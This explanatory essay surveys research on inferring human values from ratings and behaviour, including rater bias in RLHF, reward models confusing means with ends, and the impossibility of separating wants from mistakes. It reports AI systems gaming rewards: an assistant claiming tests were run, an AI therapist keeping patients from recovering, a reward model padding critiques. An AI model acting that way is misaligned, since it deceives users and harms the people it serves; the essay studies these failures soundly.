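Sometimes a rater pays no attention to a difference because they can't observe it. For example, a coding assistant may report that it ran all the tests, and a rater who sees only the report can't tell whether it did. In Xing's model, *β* is then 0, and the rating carries no information about whether the assistant ran the tests. Similarly, someone who gives a thumbs-up to encouraging advice doesn't yet know what will happen when they follow it.

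*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, discusses a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that an AI which perfectly maximised people's ratings would kill them. One participant explains that training could encourage deception because raters mark down the misrepresentations they catch and reward those they miss, leaving the ones they can't detect. The same participant doubts that this must be lethal, because raters also reward much behaviour that really is good. The participant suggests that an AI given a trillion varied examples of happy people might learn a concept of happiness that was right in every way that mattered.

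The other participant agrees that an AI would probably learn such a concept, but expects that training on ratings would make it pursue high ratings instead. Also, even a trillion examples wouldn't teach an AI that a fact matters if raters couldn't see that fact in any of them, because their ratings would be the same whether or not it was true. So the hopeful view depends on people knowing the relevant facts in at least some of the cases they rate.

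The remedy here is to let raters see more, for example by giving them the test logs or asking them a month later whether the advice was good. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction is a step in this direction. Delayed ratings introduce memory errors, though. One participant in the dialogue remembers spending about 30% of a day at a theme park in queues, when the actual figure was 95%.

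### Means rated as ends

Raters also judge things by the results they expect from them. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference will cook more vegetables even for the person who dislikes them, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that mistaking a means for an end in this way can lead a machine to the worst possible behaviour.

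The example has three states: waiting, worth 0 per turn; an unpleasant but necessary step, worth −1; and a goal, worth a large number, say 20. While waiting, the machine can try to reach the step. Suppose it succeeds 2% of the time. From the step, it can stay or move on to the goal, after which it returns to waiting. The best the machine can do is repeat this full cycle, which takes 52 turns on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per turn.

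Now suppose that raters favour the step because it leads to the goal, and the reward model gives it +1 but scores everything else correctly. A full cycle then earns 21 in 52 turns, or 0.40 per turn, while staying at the step forever earns 1 per turn. The machine therefore stays there. Its true reward is −1 per turn, the lowest possible in this world.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a slight confusion of this sort is sufficient if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also prove that the standard method of fitting a reward model can cause this confusion. If raters compare single steps and judge each one by what it could lead to, the fitted scores will reflect those prospects instead of the immediate reward.

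Something like this happened in Atari experiments published in 2018. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to use a ladder to get a key. It had learned its reward function from people, who approved of climbing, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model might give credit for each short success. Since a cured patient stops coming, the AI could get the most reward by never moving beyond short exercises.

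The proofs cover only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever a valuable goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. A chatbot that writes one answer and stops has little opportunity to repeat such a step. The problem is more realistic for AI agents that work on a task for days, or assistants that people talk to for months.

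### Trusting some ratings less than others

If raters' mistakes follow patterns, a better human model might correct for them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley–Terry formula but give each comparison its own *β*. A language model estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a known bias, such as letting money already spent influence a decision. Then

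$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where *θ* is the level of suspicion at which *β* falls to one half, and *k* is how sharply it falls. With *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a choice that is 90% likely to be biased gets a *β* of 0.02, and one that is 10% likely to be biased gets 0.98. Three biased ratings then have much less influence than one sound one.

The main experiment used about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one. The researchers made the biased answer the preferred one in three out of four comparisons, then trained a chatbot on the resulting reward model. This chatbot chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a chatbot trained the same way but with *β* fixed at 1, and 42.4% for the model before this training. Other fixed values of *β* did no better than 1, which makes sense because they discount good and bad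 ratings equally.

That is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The biased ratings were simulated, and every question had a known sound answer, which the researchers used to choose *k* and *θ*. The method also works only for biases that the language model can detect. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time. A language model that had itself learned to favour flattery would probably not flag raters who do.

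Horter and colleagues acknowledge that the method risks being paternalistic because it overrules people's stated preferences. They defend it on the grounds that psychologists have documented these particular errors for decades. This defence is convincing for errors in judging probability, but much less so for matters of taste.

### Ratings as regret

Another model of human judgement addresses the confusion of means with ends. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) suggest that people judge an unfinished piece of work by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best that was possible from that point, and that they take into account how they expect the work to continue. A half-finished proof on the right track may be better than a longer one heading for a dead end, although neither has proved anything yet.

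A machine that minimised regret would solve the three-state example. Moving on from the unpleasant step has no regret because it is the best action, while staying has a regret of about 1.37 every turn, so the machine would move on. This works if the machine knows the regret exactly, but Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues in which machines that had learned only an approximation of a similar quantity did badly.

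Kim and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 16,000 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the larger model won 60.1% of the time with the regret method, 44.5% with DPO and 63.9% with a third method, KTO. KTO also departs from the standard model, but it is based on the assumption that raters mind losses more than they value gains. The results therefore don't show that regret works better than other departures.

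These experiments also provide little evidence about human raters, because the comparisons were synthetic and AI models judged the results. The regret method also beat DPO on most mathematics tests, where the preferred answer in training was the correct one. Regret did not influence those labels, so the method's advantage there must come from something other than a better account of how people rate.

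### Learning from written reasons

Researchers can ask raters why they preferred an answer, or skip the ratings and ask people for their values directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. With only two options, such a model can easily make the right choice for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, the model and a human reviewer prefer the same account of the French Revolution. The model cites its better structure and says that both accounts are accurate, while the reviewer chose it because the other contained errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices.

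Wang and colleagues gave their model the usual reward for a correct choice, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique matched those of a human reviewer. They had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 comparisons. For the rest, another network predicted whether the critique would have earned the bonus.

On seven benchmarks, the smaller of the two reward models chose correctly an average of 63.4% of the time, versus 61.6% for the same model without the bonus. (The paper reports the first figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its results for the seven benchmarks.) The difference was larger in chatbots trained with the reward models. According to four AI judges, the chatbot trained with the bonus won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. It also wrote shorter answers.

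The bonus was also a proxy, and the reward model learned to exploit it. When the researchers scored critiques by how many of the human's points they included, the model listed as many criticisms as it could. After the researchers penalised irrelevant points, the model eventually started repeating the same criticism, so they had to make the scoring program check for repetition too.

Written reasons seem most useful for faults that people can describe but a choice alone doesn't reveal, such as factual errors. They would help less with values that people struggle to put into words, since OpenAI's testers could have written only that the new model felt slightly off.

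## A proof that behaviour alone does not fix values

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagined a computer with unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano called this the "easy" goal inference problem because real learners have far less information, but he thought it was wide open. More ratings, or more careful ones, may therefore not be enough to fix a flawed reward model.

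The table would let a machine imitate the person perfectly, including her mistakes. To do better than her, the machine needs information about which entries are mistakes, and the table doesn't contain it. Machine learning systems usually improve as their models become more accurate, but that can't help here because the machine already has the most accurate model possible. Christiano therefore considered the model of human error "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later.

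A crude model of human error is good enough for a narrow task such as driving across town, where people are roughly rational and their mistakes look like noise. Christiano doubted that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also suspected that the most principled answer to what a brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn.

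### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner *p* that turns it into a policy *π*:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains everything that affects her behaviour apart from what she wants, including foresight, false beliefs, habits and biases. Noisy rationality is one of many kinds of planner.

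A learner sees only *π* and has to infer *p* and *R* from it. Mindermann and Armstrong make this easier by assuming that the learner knows *π* exactly. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof is one line long and uses the planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Similarly, knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't tell you what the first number is.

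Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The second is that a learner may have watched a person in too few situations to see all her preferences, but watching her in others can reveal them. The ambiguity between planner and reward function remains no matter how many situations the learner sees.

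### One cigarette

Suppose Ruth lights a cigarette after dinner. Here are six ways to read what she did, with made-up rewards for the first three.

| What Ruth wants | Reward for lighting up | Reward for not lighting up | Her planner | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke, despite the risk | 0.3 | 0 | Picks the better option | Keep her supplied |
| To stop smoking | −0.6 | 0 | Gives in to cravings | Help her stop |
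| To stay healthy | −0.6 | 0 | Picks what seems better, but thinks this brand is safe | Tell her the facts |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and does what Ruth does | Anything at all |
| To do whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Keep her life exactly as it is |
| To do anything else | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Thwart her constantly |

All six rows are equally consistent with Ruth lighting the cigarette. The last three are what Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate pairs, which anyone can build for any behaviour. They apply to everything Ruth does, so the fifth row also gives her the maximum reward for missing her bus. The sixth row reverses both signs in the fifth and predicts the same behaviour, because picking the lowest reversed reward is the same as picking the highest original one.

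Sensible readings of the same behaviour, not just absurd ones, can contradict each other completely. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier draft of the same work, gives an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls instead of folding. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and Alice is acting rationally in both cases.

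The same issue arises when the player is a machine. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from choices in games, and notes that an action's value can change with assumptions about planning or the other player, even if the preferences stay the same.

### How badly a wrong reading could turn out

A policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, depends on which reward function is used to judge it. Suppose a machine has studied Ruth and now acts for her by following some policy *π*. Mindermann and Armstrong, using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, show that

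$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

The left side is the most Ruth could lose from this policy, and the right side is half of what she could lose from the worst policy.

To see why, suppose that under the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, the best scores 10 and the worst scores −10. The most anyone could lose is then 20. A policy that scores 6 loses only 4 if this reward function is right. If the opposite one is right, the policy scores −6 when it could have scored 10, so it loses 16. A policy that scores 0 loses 10 either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Both reward functions fit everything Ruth does, so watching her for a lifetime would not improve that guarantee.

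The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that a machine will probably do this badly. Anyone who is sure that Ruth isn't systematically pursuing the opposite of what she wants can ignore the bound, but that confidence can't have come from her behaviour alone.

Building uncertainty about the reward function into the machine doesn't solve the problem either. As Rohin Shah explains in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), a machine that had taken in all possible information would maximise the average of the reward functions that remained possible. If a reward function and its opposite remained equally likely, the average would be zero for every action, and the machine would have no reason to choose one action over another.

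The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly. If an advertisement doubles Ruth's smoking, a machine that treats every purchase as rational will count the advertisement as having helped her. A machine that correctly models her as irrational poses a different risk, because it could often increase her reward by taking decisions away from her.

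### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists face a similar problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of observations. They usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A learner could do the same with planners and reward functions, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this fails:

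1. Any planner and reward function that fit Ruth's behaviour also generate it, once a program applies one to the other. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into a degenerate pair. For the Ruth who wants nothing, they attach a reward of zero to everything. For the Ruth who wants to do whatever she does, they give a reward of 1 to each thing she does and add a search for the highest reward.
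3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest pair possible.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.
5. The sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it includes facts about her mistakes that her behaviour doesn't settle.

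If *K* is the length of the shortest program, the first three steps amount to

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{any pair that fits}) + c$$

where *c* is a small constant.

Mindermann and Armstrong offer evidence, but no proof, that a sensible pair is longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of a shopper would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

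This is the weakest part of the case, because a sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Ruth's brain contains wants and a flawed method of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both, and the degenerate pairs would then be a few lines longer. That seems unlikely, since nothing in evolution favoured keeping wants and mistakes separate, but it isn't impossible. The objection doesn't affect the argument about reversed signs, because a program that looks for the lowest number is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

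The argument also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs and reverse the signs add at most *c* to a program's length. They rely on intuition for how small *c* should be, and it is a long-standing open question which languages are reasonable. But the loophole is hard to exploit, because someone would already have to know what the sensible pair is to design a language that makes it short.

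Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but a learner could get around this by combining them, for example by treating Ruth as indifferent on weekdays and, at weekends, as wanting whatever she does.

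### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Mindermann and Armstrong regard their theorem as an instance of this. They call the missing premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these beliefs from observations alone. One example is the belief that Ruth's cravings are not what she really wants.

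*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026, first posted in December 2025) applies Hume's argument to current AI systems. A rater may prefer one chatbot answer to another out of deep moral commitment, whim or conformity, or because they misread the answers or want to influence what the AI does later. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Some methods assume that a person has a utility function and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri objects that this only moves the gap between facts and values into the assumption, which is itself a normative commitment.

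Spizzirri also considers several possible solutions. Moral realists believe in objective moral facts, which a machine might estimate from enough evidence about people. But realists disagree about what those facts are, and nobody knows how to check whether a machine has found them or only the biases of its sample. Constructivists think moral truths come from a rational procedure, so engineers could build in the procedure. But they would first have to choose among rival procedures, which they can't do from behaviour alone. Spizzirri thinks continual retraining is a step in the right direction, but the new data would still only record what people chose.

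These objections are stronger against a machine meant to find out what is right than against one meant to find out what Ruth wants. What she wants may be an ordinary fact about her mind, even if what she ought to do is not. But inferring what she wants would still require assumptions about how wants affect behaviour, so the theorem remains a problem even for people who aren't troubled by Hume.

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) treats a person's values as something they learn about from evidence such as pleasure and disgust, which other facts can explain away. Someone disgusted by escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, might think less of the dish, then partly reverse that judgement when he remembers that he automatically recoils from eating any insect. Ruth could similarly discount the pleasure of her first puff as relief from withdrawal. However, an observer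 of her behaviour doesn't see that pleasure, and treating it as evidence of her values is also a normative assumption, though a modest one.

### What people assume about one another

People constantly infer each other's values from behaviour, which the theorem seems to rule out. They can usually tell when someone is angry, and they agree that drink impairs judgement. Mindermann and Armstrong answer that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

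In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem of learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because researchers may be able to extract the assumptions people already use, rather than derive the right ones from first principles. A machine with those assumptions could use them to infer anyone's values, whereas one person's values are little help in inferring another's.

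*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests some possible assumptions, for example that regret is bad and that what people say should mostly agree with what they do. A reader of that post proposed that people understand one another by using their own, similar brains to simulate other minds. This would explain why people have more trouble understanding those whose minds work very differently.

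One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people's assumptions are just as hard to identify as their values. Armstrong agreed that they were no easier to extract, but didn't think either task was impossible. The commenter also pointed out that people misjudge one another. If Ruth's sister wrongly believes Ruth smokes only to annoy her, a machine that copies the sister's assumptions may copy that mistake. To avoid this, it would need to predict what the sister would conclude with more time and better information.

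Researchers do not yet know how many assumptions a machine needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough. Once the machine roughly understood the difference, it could learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Someone might pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, which is a bias, or because it tastes better, which is a preference, but the two have much the same form. Moral feelings about purity similarly reuse some of the brain's machinery for disgust. A machine without the right starting assumptions would learn from a psychology paper only that a human had written it. Researchers can test which case is closer to the truth by using language models, which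 learn from this kind of writing.

### Watching more, and looking inside

The theorem still holds if we watch people in more situations, because more observations can rule out particular combinations of planner and reward function, but never a reward function by itself. Ruth might buy nicotine patches, or ask a friend to hide her lighter. Alice might glimpse Bob's cards, and what she did next would probably show whether she wanted him or his money. In practice this kind of evidence is very useful, but only to someone who assumes that people hide lighters because they want to smoke less. Armstrong points out that for every Alice who loves money there is a possible Alice who loves Bob and acts identically in every situation, although she wouldn't be recognisably human.

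What people approve of may be more informative than further observations of what they do. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post suggested comparing the two. Ruth smokes, but she might approve of an assistant that refused to buy her cigarettes. If her wants are the same in both cases, the difference must come from biases that affect her actions and her approval differently. The comparison wouldn't show whether her actions or her approval were more biased, since she might approve of the refusal only because smokers feel they should.

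The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside the brain could still reveal a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* half. Both programs call in the hand described above, but anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants money, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

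The variables in a brain aren't labelled. The commenter who objected to Armstrong's proposal predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to read people's models of the world within ten years. Armstrong conceded that for the moment neuroscience was mainly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the possibilities. Ruth's brain also contains models of other people, including their likes and dislikes, so someone would have to decide which likes were hers. Even a perfect scan that found both a craving and a plan to stop would not settle which of them a machine should serve.

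### Assumptions weak enough to accept

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a weak assumption about someone's behaviour can narrow down her values. It studies a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers, and assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict her best option well by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can reliably work out how much she values the other options, because someone who now watches only thrillers gives no sign of whether she prefers comedies to westerns.

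If she instead becomes noisily rational about her true preferences, she will still choose the other genres occasionally, and a learner can infer how much she likes them from how often she does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the learner can recover her values in this case if *β* is known and the rewards sum to a fixed total.

A film viewer can easily satisfy the weaker assumption, but even that assumption is probably false for an addict. Ruth's nightly cigarette, like Anna's crisps, may not be her best option however long she keeps choosing it.

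Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't require anyone to find the best option. They set an upper limit on how far each person falls short of it:

$$\text{best possible average reward} - \text{this person's average reward} \le \varepsilon$$

Each person's behaviour then excludes some reward functions, and adding people can shrink the set that remains but never enlarge it.

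Suppose Ruth smokes on nine evenings out of ten and her sister on one out of ten, and both want the same things. Let *g* be how much better an evening without a cigarette is than an evening with one. If *g* is positive, Ruth loses an average of 0.9*g* per evening, so if her average loss is at most 0.2, *g* can't exceed 0.22. If *g* is negative, her sister loses an average of 0.9|*g*| per evening, so if her sister's average loss is at most 0.05, *g* can't be below −0.06. Without these limits, *g* could be anything from −2 to 2.

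Ng and Russell found that a reward function that values everything equally fits any behaviour, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues need further rules to exclude it. Their method also needs someone to supply the limits. If Ruth's limit were 0.45 instead of 0.2, *g* could be as high as 0.5, and her behaviour cannot show which limit is right.

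## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

A learner can know a limit on how much Ruth loses through her mistakes without knowing which mistakes she makes. A learner that knows more about a person's mistakes can sometimes work out that he prefers the option he chooses less often. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such a learner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for people who are misinformed or give in to temptation.

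One approach starts with a generative model, a program that simulates what someone would do given their tastes, beliefs and weaknesses. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer these from a real person's actions. Each possible combination becomes more or less probable depending on how likely someone with that combination would have been to act as the real person did.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

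In the model, a person walks through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. He is noisily rational, but may be wrong about which restaurants are open, and may discount the future hyperbolically. A reward *U* that is *d* steps away then feels worth

$$\frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

where *k* measures his impatience. Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

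Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Tom, doughnuts are worth 6, and *k* is 1. When the doughnut shop is eight steps away and the café ten, the doughnuts feel worth 0.67 and the meal 0.91, so he sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, with the café two steps further on, the doughnuts feel worth 6 and the meal 3.3, so he goes in.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of impatient person. A naive one plans as if he will always weigh things as he does now, so he takes the shortest road to the café, which passes a tempting shop, and gives in on the way. A sophisticated one foresees that he would give in, so he takes a longer road that avoids the shop.

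Suppose a learner watches Tom on three evenings. On Monday and Wednesday, the only road to the café passes the doughnut shop, and he eats doughnuts. On Tuesday, a longer road is open, and he takes it to the café. The table gives made-up probabilities of each action for three possible versions of Tom.

| What Tom is like | Doughnuts on Monday | Long road to the café on Tuesday | Doughnuts on Wednesday | All three |
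|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0162 |
| Prefers the café and is never tempted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Prefers the café, is easily tempted and knows it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.384 |

A learner that ignores temptation has only the first two rows. If it starts out thinking them equally likely, it ends up 94% confident that Tom prefers doughnuts:

$$\frac{0.0162}{0.0162 + 0.001} = 0.94$$

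A learner that allows for temptation might also start with a 50% chance that he prefers doughnuts, and divide the other 50% equally between the two café rows. It ends up 92% confident that he prefers the café:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.384}{0.5 \times 0.0162 + 0.25 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.384} = 0.92$$

The reversal depends on Tuesday's detour, which makes little sense for someone who wants doughnuts. Without it, the second learner would still be 71% confident that Tom prefers doughnuts. With it, even a 2% initial chance of temptation would make the café slightly more likely.

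Evans and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a person ate doughnuts twice and took a detour to the café once. Their learner gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café. It was less confident than the learner in the example because it also allowed for very erratic choices, which would make the detour weak evidence of his preference. When they lowered the starting probability of erratic behaviour, the probability that he preferred the café rose. A model that left out temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

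False beliefs are another possible explanation. If there is a closed noodle shop on the long road, he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner allows for this by estimating his tastes and beliefs together, so a strong taste for noodles is plausible only if he probably thought the shop was open.

### Comparing the learner with people

The walkers were fictional and had no real preferences to check, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judges. They showed 120 people two walks suggesting that the walker liked the café, then a third in which the walker either ended up getting doughnuts or took a detour. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the doughnuts, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour.

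Another 71 people saw a walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They suggested an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop, more often than temptation. The learner also ranked temptation below these explanations. Temptation could explain the walks only if the café was better than the doughnuts by about the right amount.

Fifty people saw the three walks, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the learner's 59%, but a split of 27 to 23 could easily be chance. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count meals, because if they did, nearly everyone would have answered "doughnuts". Human judges can also share the same mistaken assumptions, and Evans and colleagues recommended finding another standard.

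### When mistakes help

Tom's weakness made his preference easier to infer, because without it he would have had no reason to take a detour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrationality helps in this way quite often. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 randomly generated worlds. For seven of the eight, at some strength of the bias, a learner that correctly modelled the bias inferred rewards better from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

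For example, in some traffic a rational driver will make the same manoeuvre whether or not she likes speed. A driver who doesn't plan far ahead will start to overtake anyway if she likes speed, and stay in lane if she doesn't.

However, a learner that treated biased people as noisily rational sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength could still do better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

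### Short-sighted plans and slips

People also fail to think ahead, lose track of what they were trying to do, and do things they didn't intend. Someone who turns back for her keys one step outside the door probably made a slip, but if she turns back at the bus stop, she probably failed to plan.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models all three kinds of mistake. At each step, the simulated person has a small chance of confusing the goal with a similar one. She plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out those steps, and then plans again. Occasionally she does something that wasn't in the plan.

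In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 animations of a character trying to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. The animations paused so people could guess which gem the character wanted. In one animation, the character used a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem without collecting the keys it would need later, and got stuck.

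People recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would fail to reach that gem. The new model also inferred that the red gem was the goal. A noisily rational model instead gave more probability to a yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach, because it is built on the assumption that people foresee the consequences of using up a key. Across all the animations, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's. It did slightly worse than simpler models when the character's only mistakes were slips.

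In the second experiment, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words but sometimes confused the goal itself and aimed for a misspelling, such as "paer" for "pear". The new model again explained people's guesses better than the alternatives. The characters' goals were known this time, but the main test was still whether the model's inferences matched those of human observers. The model hasn't been shown to work for goals as open-ended as a career.

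### People who are still learning

Inexperience also causes mistakes, and these mistakes change over time. A new listener may play a lot of jazz before learning that she doesn't like it. Models of people usually assume that habits stay the same, so they would count her early choices as evidence that she likes jazz.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models people who improve through trial and error. In its simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons, and each gives her an apple or a banana. If the buttons work at random, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. But if a beginner who doesn't know this gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples.

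In one simulation, people crossed a slippery grid with two rewards, and a learner had to infer the rewards' values from 25 possibilities. Beginners could reveal more about those values than people who already knew the grid when choices were fairly noisy, but experienced people revealed more when choices were less noisy.

The learner had to account for the person being a beginner. When it assumed that her behaviour was settled, it gave the true values a probability only slightly above the 4% expected from guessing, even after 181 attempts. It did worst on her earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. A learner that allowed for improvement usually did well, even when its model of how she improved was wrong in the details.

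These were simulations of particular ways of learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees that cover many. If their film viewer's total shortfall over *T* films is at most *f*(*T*), then always recommending the genre she chose last has

$$\text{total shortfall} \le 1 + f(T)$$

on a scale where no film is more than 1 better than another. Suppose *f*(*T*) is twice the square root of *T*. The recommendations then fall short by at most 0.21 per film over the first 100 films and 0.02 over the first 10,000.

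If she becomes noisily rational, her choices also show how much she likes the other genres. If *β* is 1 and 70% of her films are thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% westerns, a learner infers that thrillers are worth ln(70/20), or 1.25, more than comedies, and comedies ln(20/10), or 0.69, more than westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of these estimates shrinks towards zero if her own mistakes about her tastes shrink quickly enough.

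### Learning the mistakes from data

For all these learners, someone has to specify what kinds of mistake people make, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early but misses the deadline because he wrongly expected the work to take two weeks. A learner that attributes the delay to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

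Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's mistakes from their behaviour. Their planner was a neural network that predicted what a person would do, given a map and a reward function. They could train the network to match people's behaviour, then adjust the rewards until its predictions fitted a particular person.

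Because any reward function can explain any behaviour with a suitable planner, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This wasn't enough, since someone who maximises a reward in every task acts just like someone who minimises its opposite. They therefore tried two further assumptions separately:

- **Known goals in some tasks.** The network learned how the person plans from 7,000 tasks in which it knew what she wanted, then inferred her rewards in 1,000 others.
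- **Nearly optimal planning.** The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal people, then adjusted its planning and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour.

They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around grids. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and others resembled Tom. The middle column below shows how much of the available reward a machine would collect for the person if it planned perfectly using the rewards it had inferred. The last column shows how well each method predicted the moves of an optimal person after the researchers rearranged the walls.

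| What the learner assumed | Share of available reward, average for all 12 | Moves predicted correctly, optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Noisily rational planning | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Same planning in every task, known goals in some | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Same planning in every task, nearly optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
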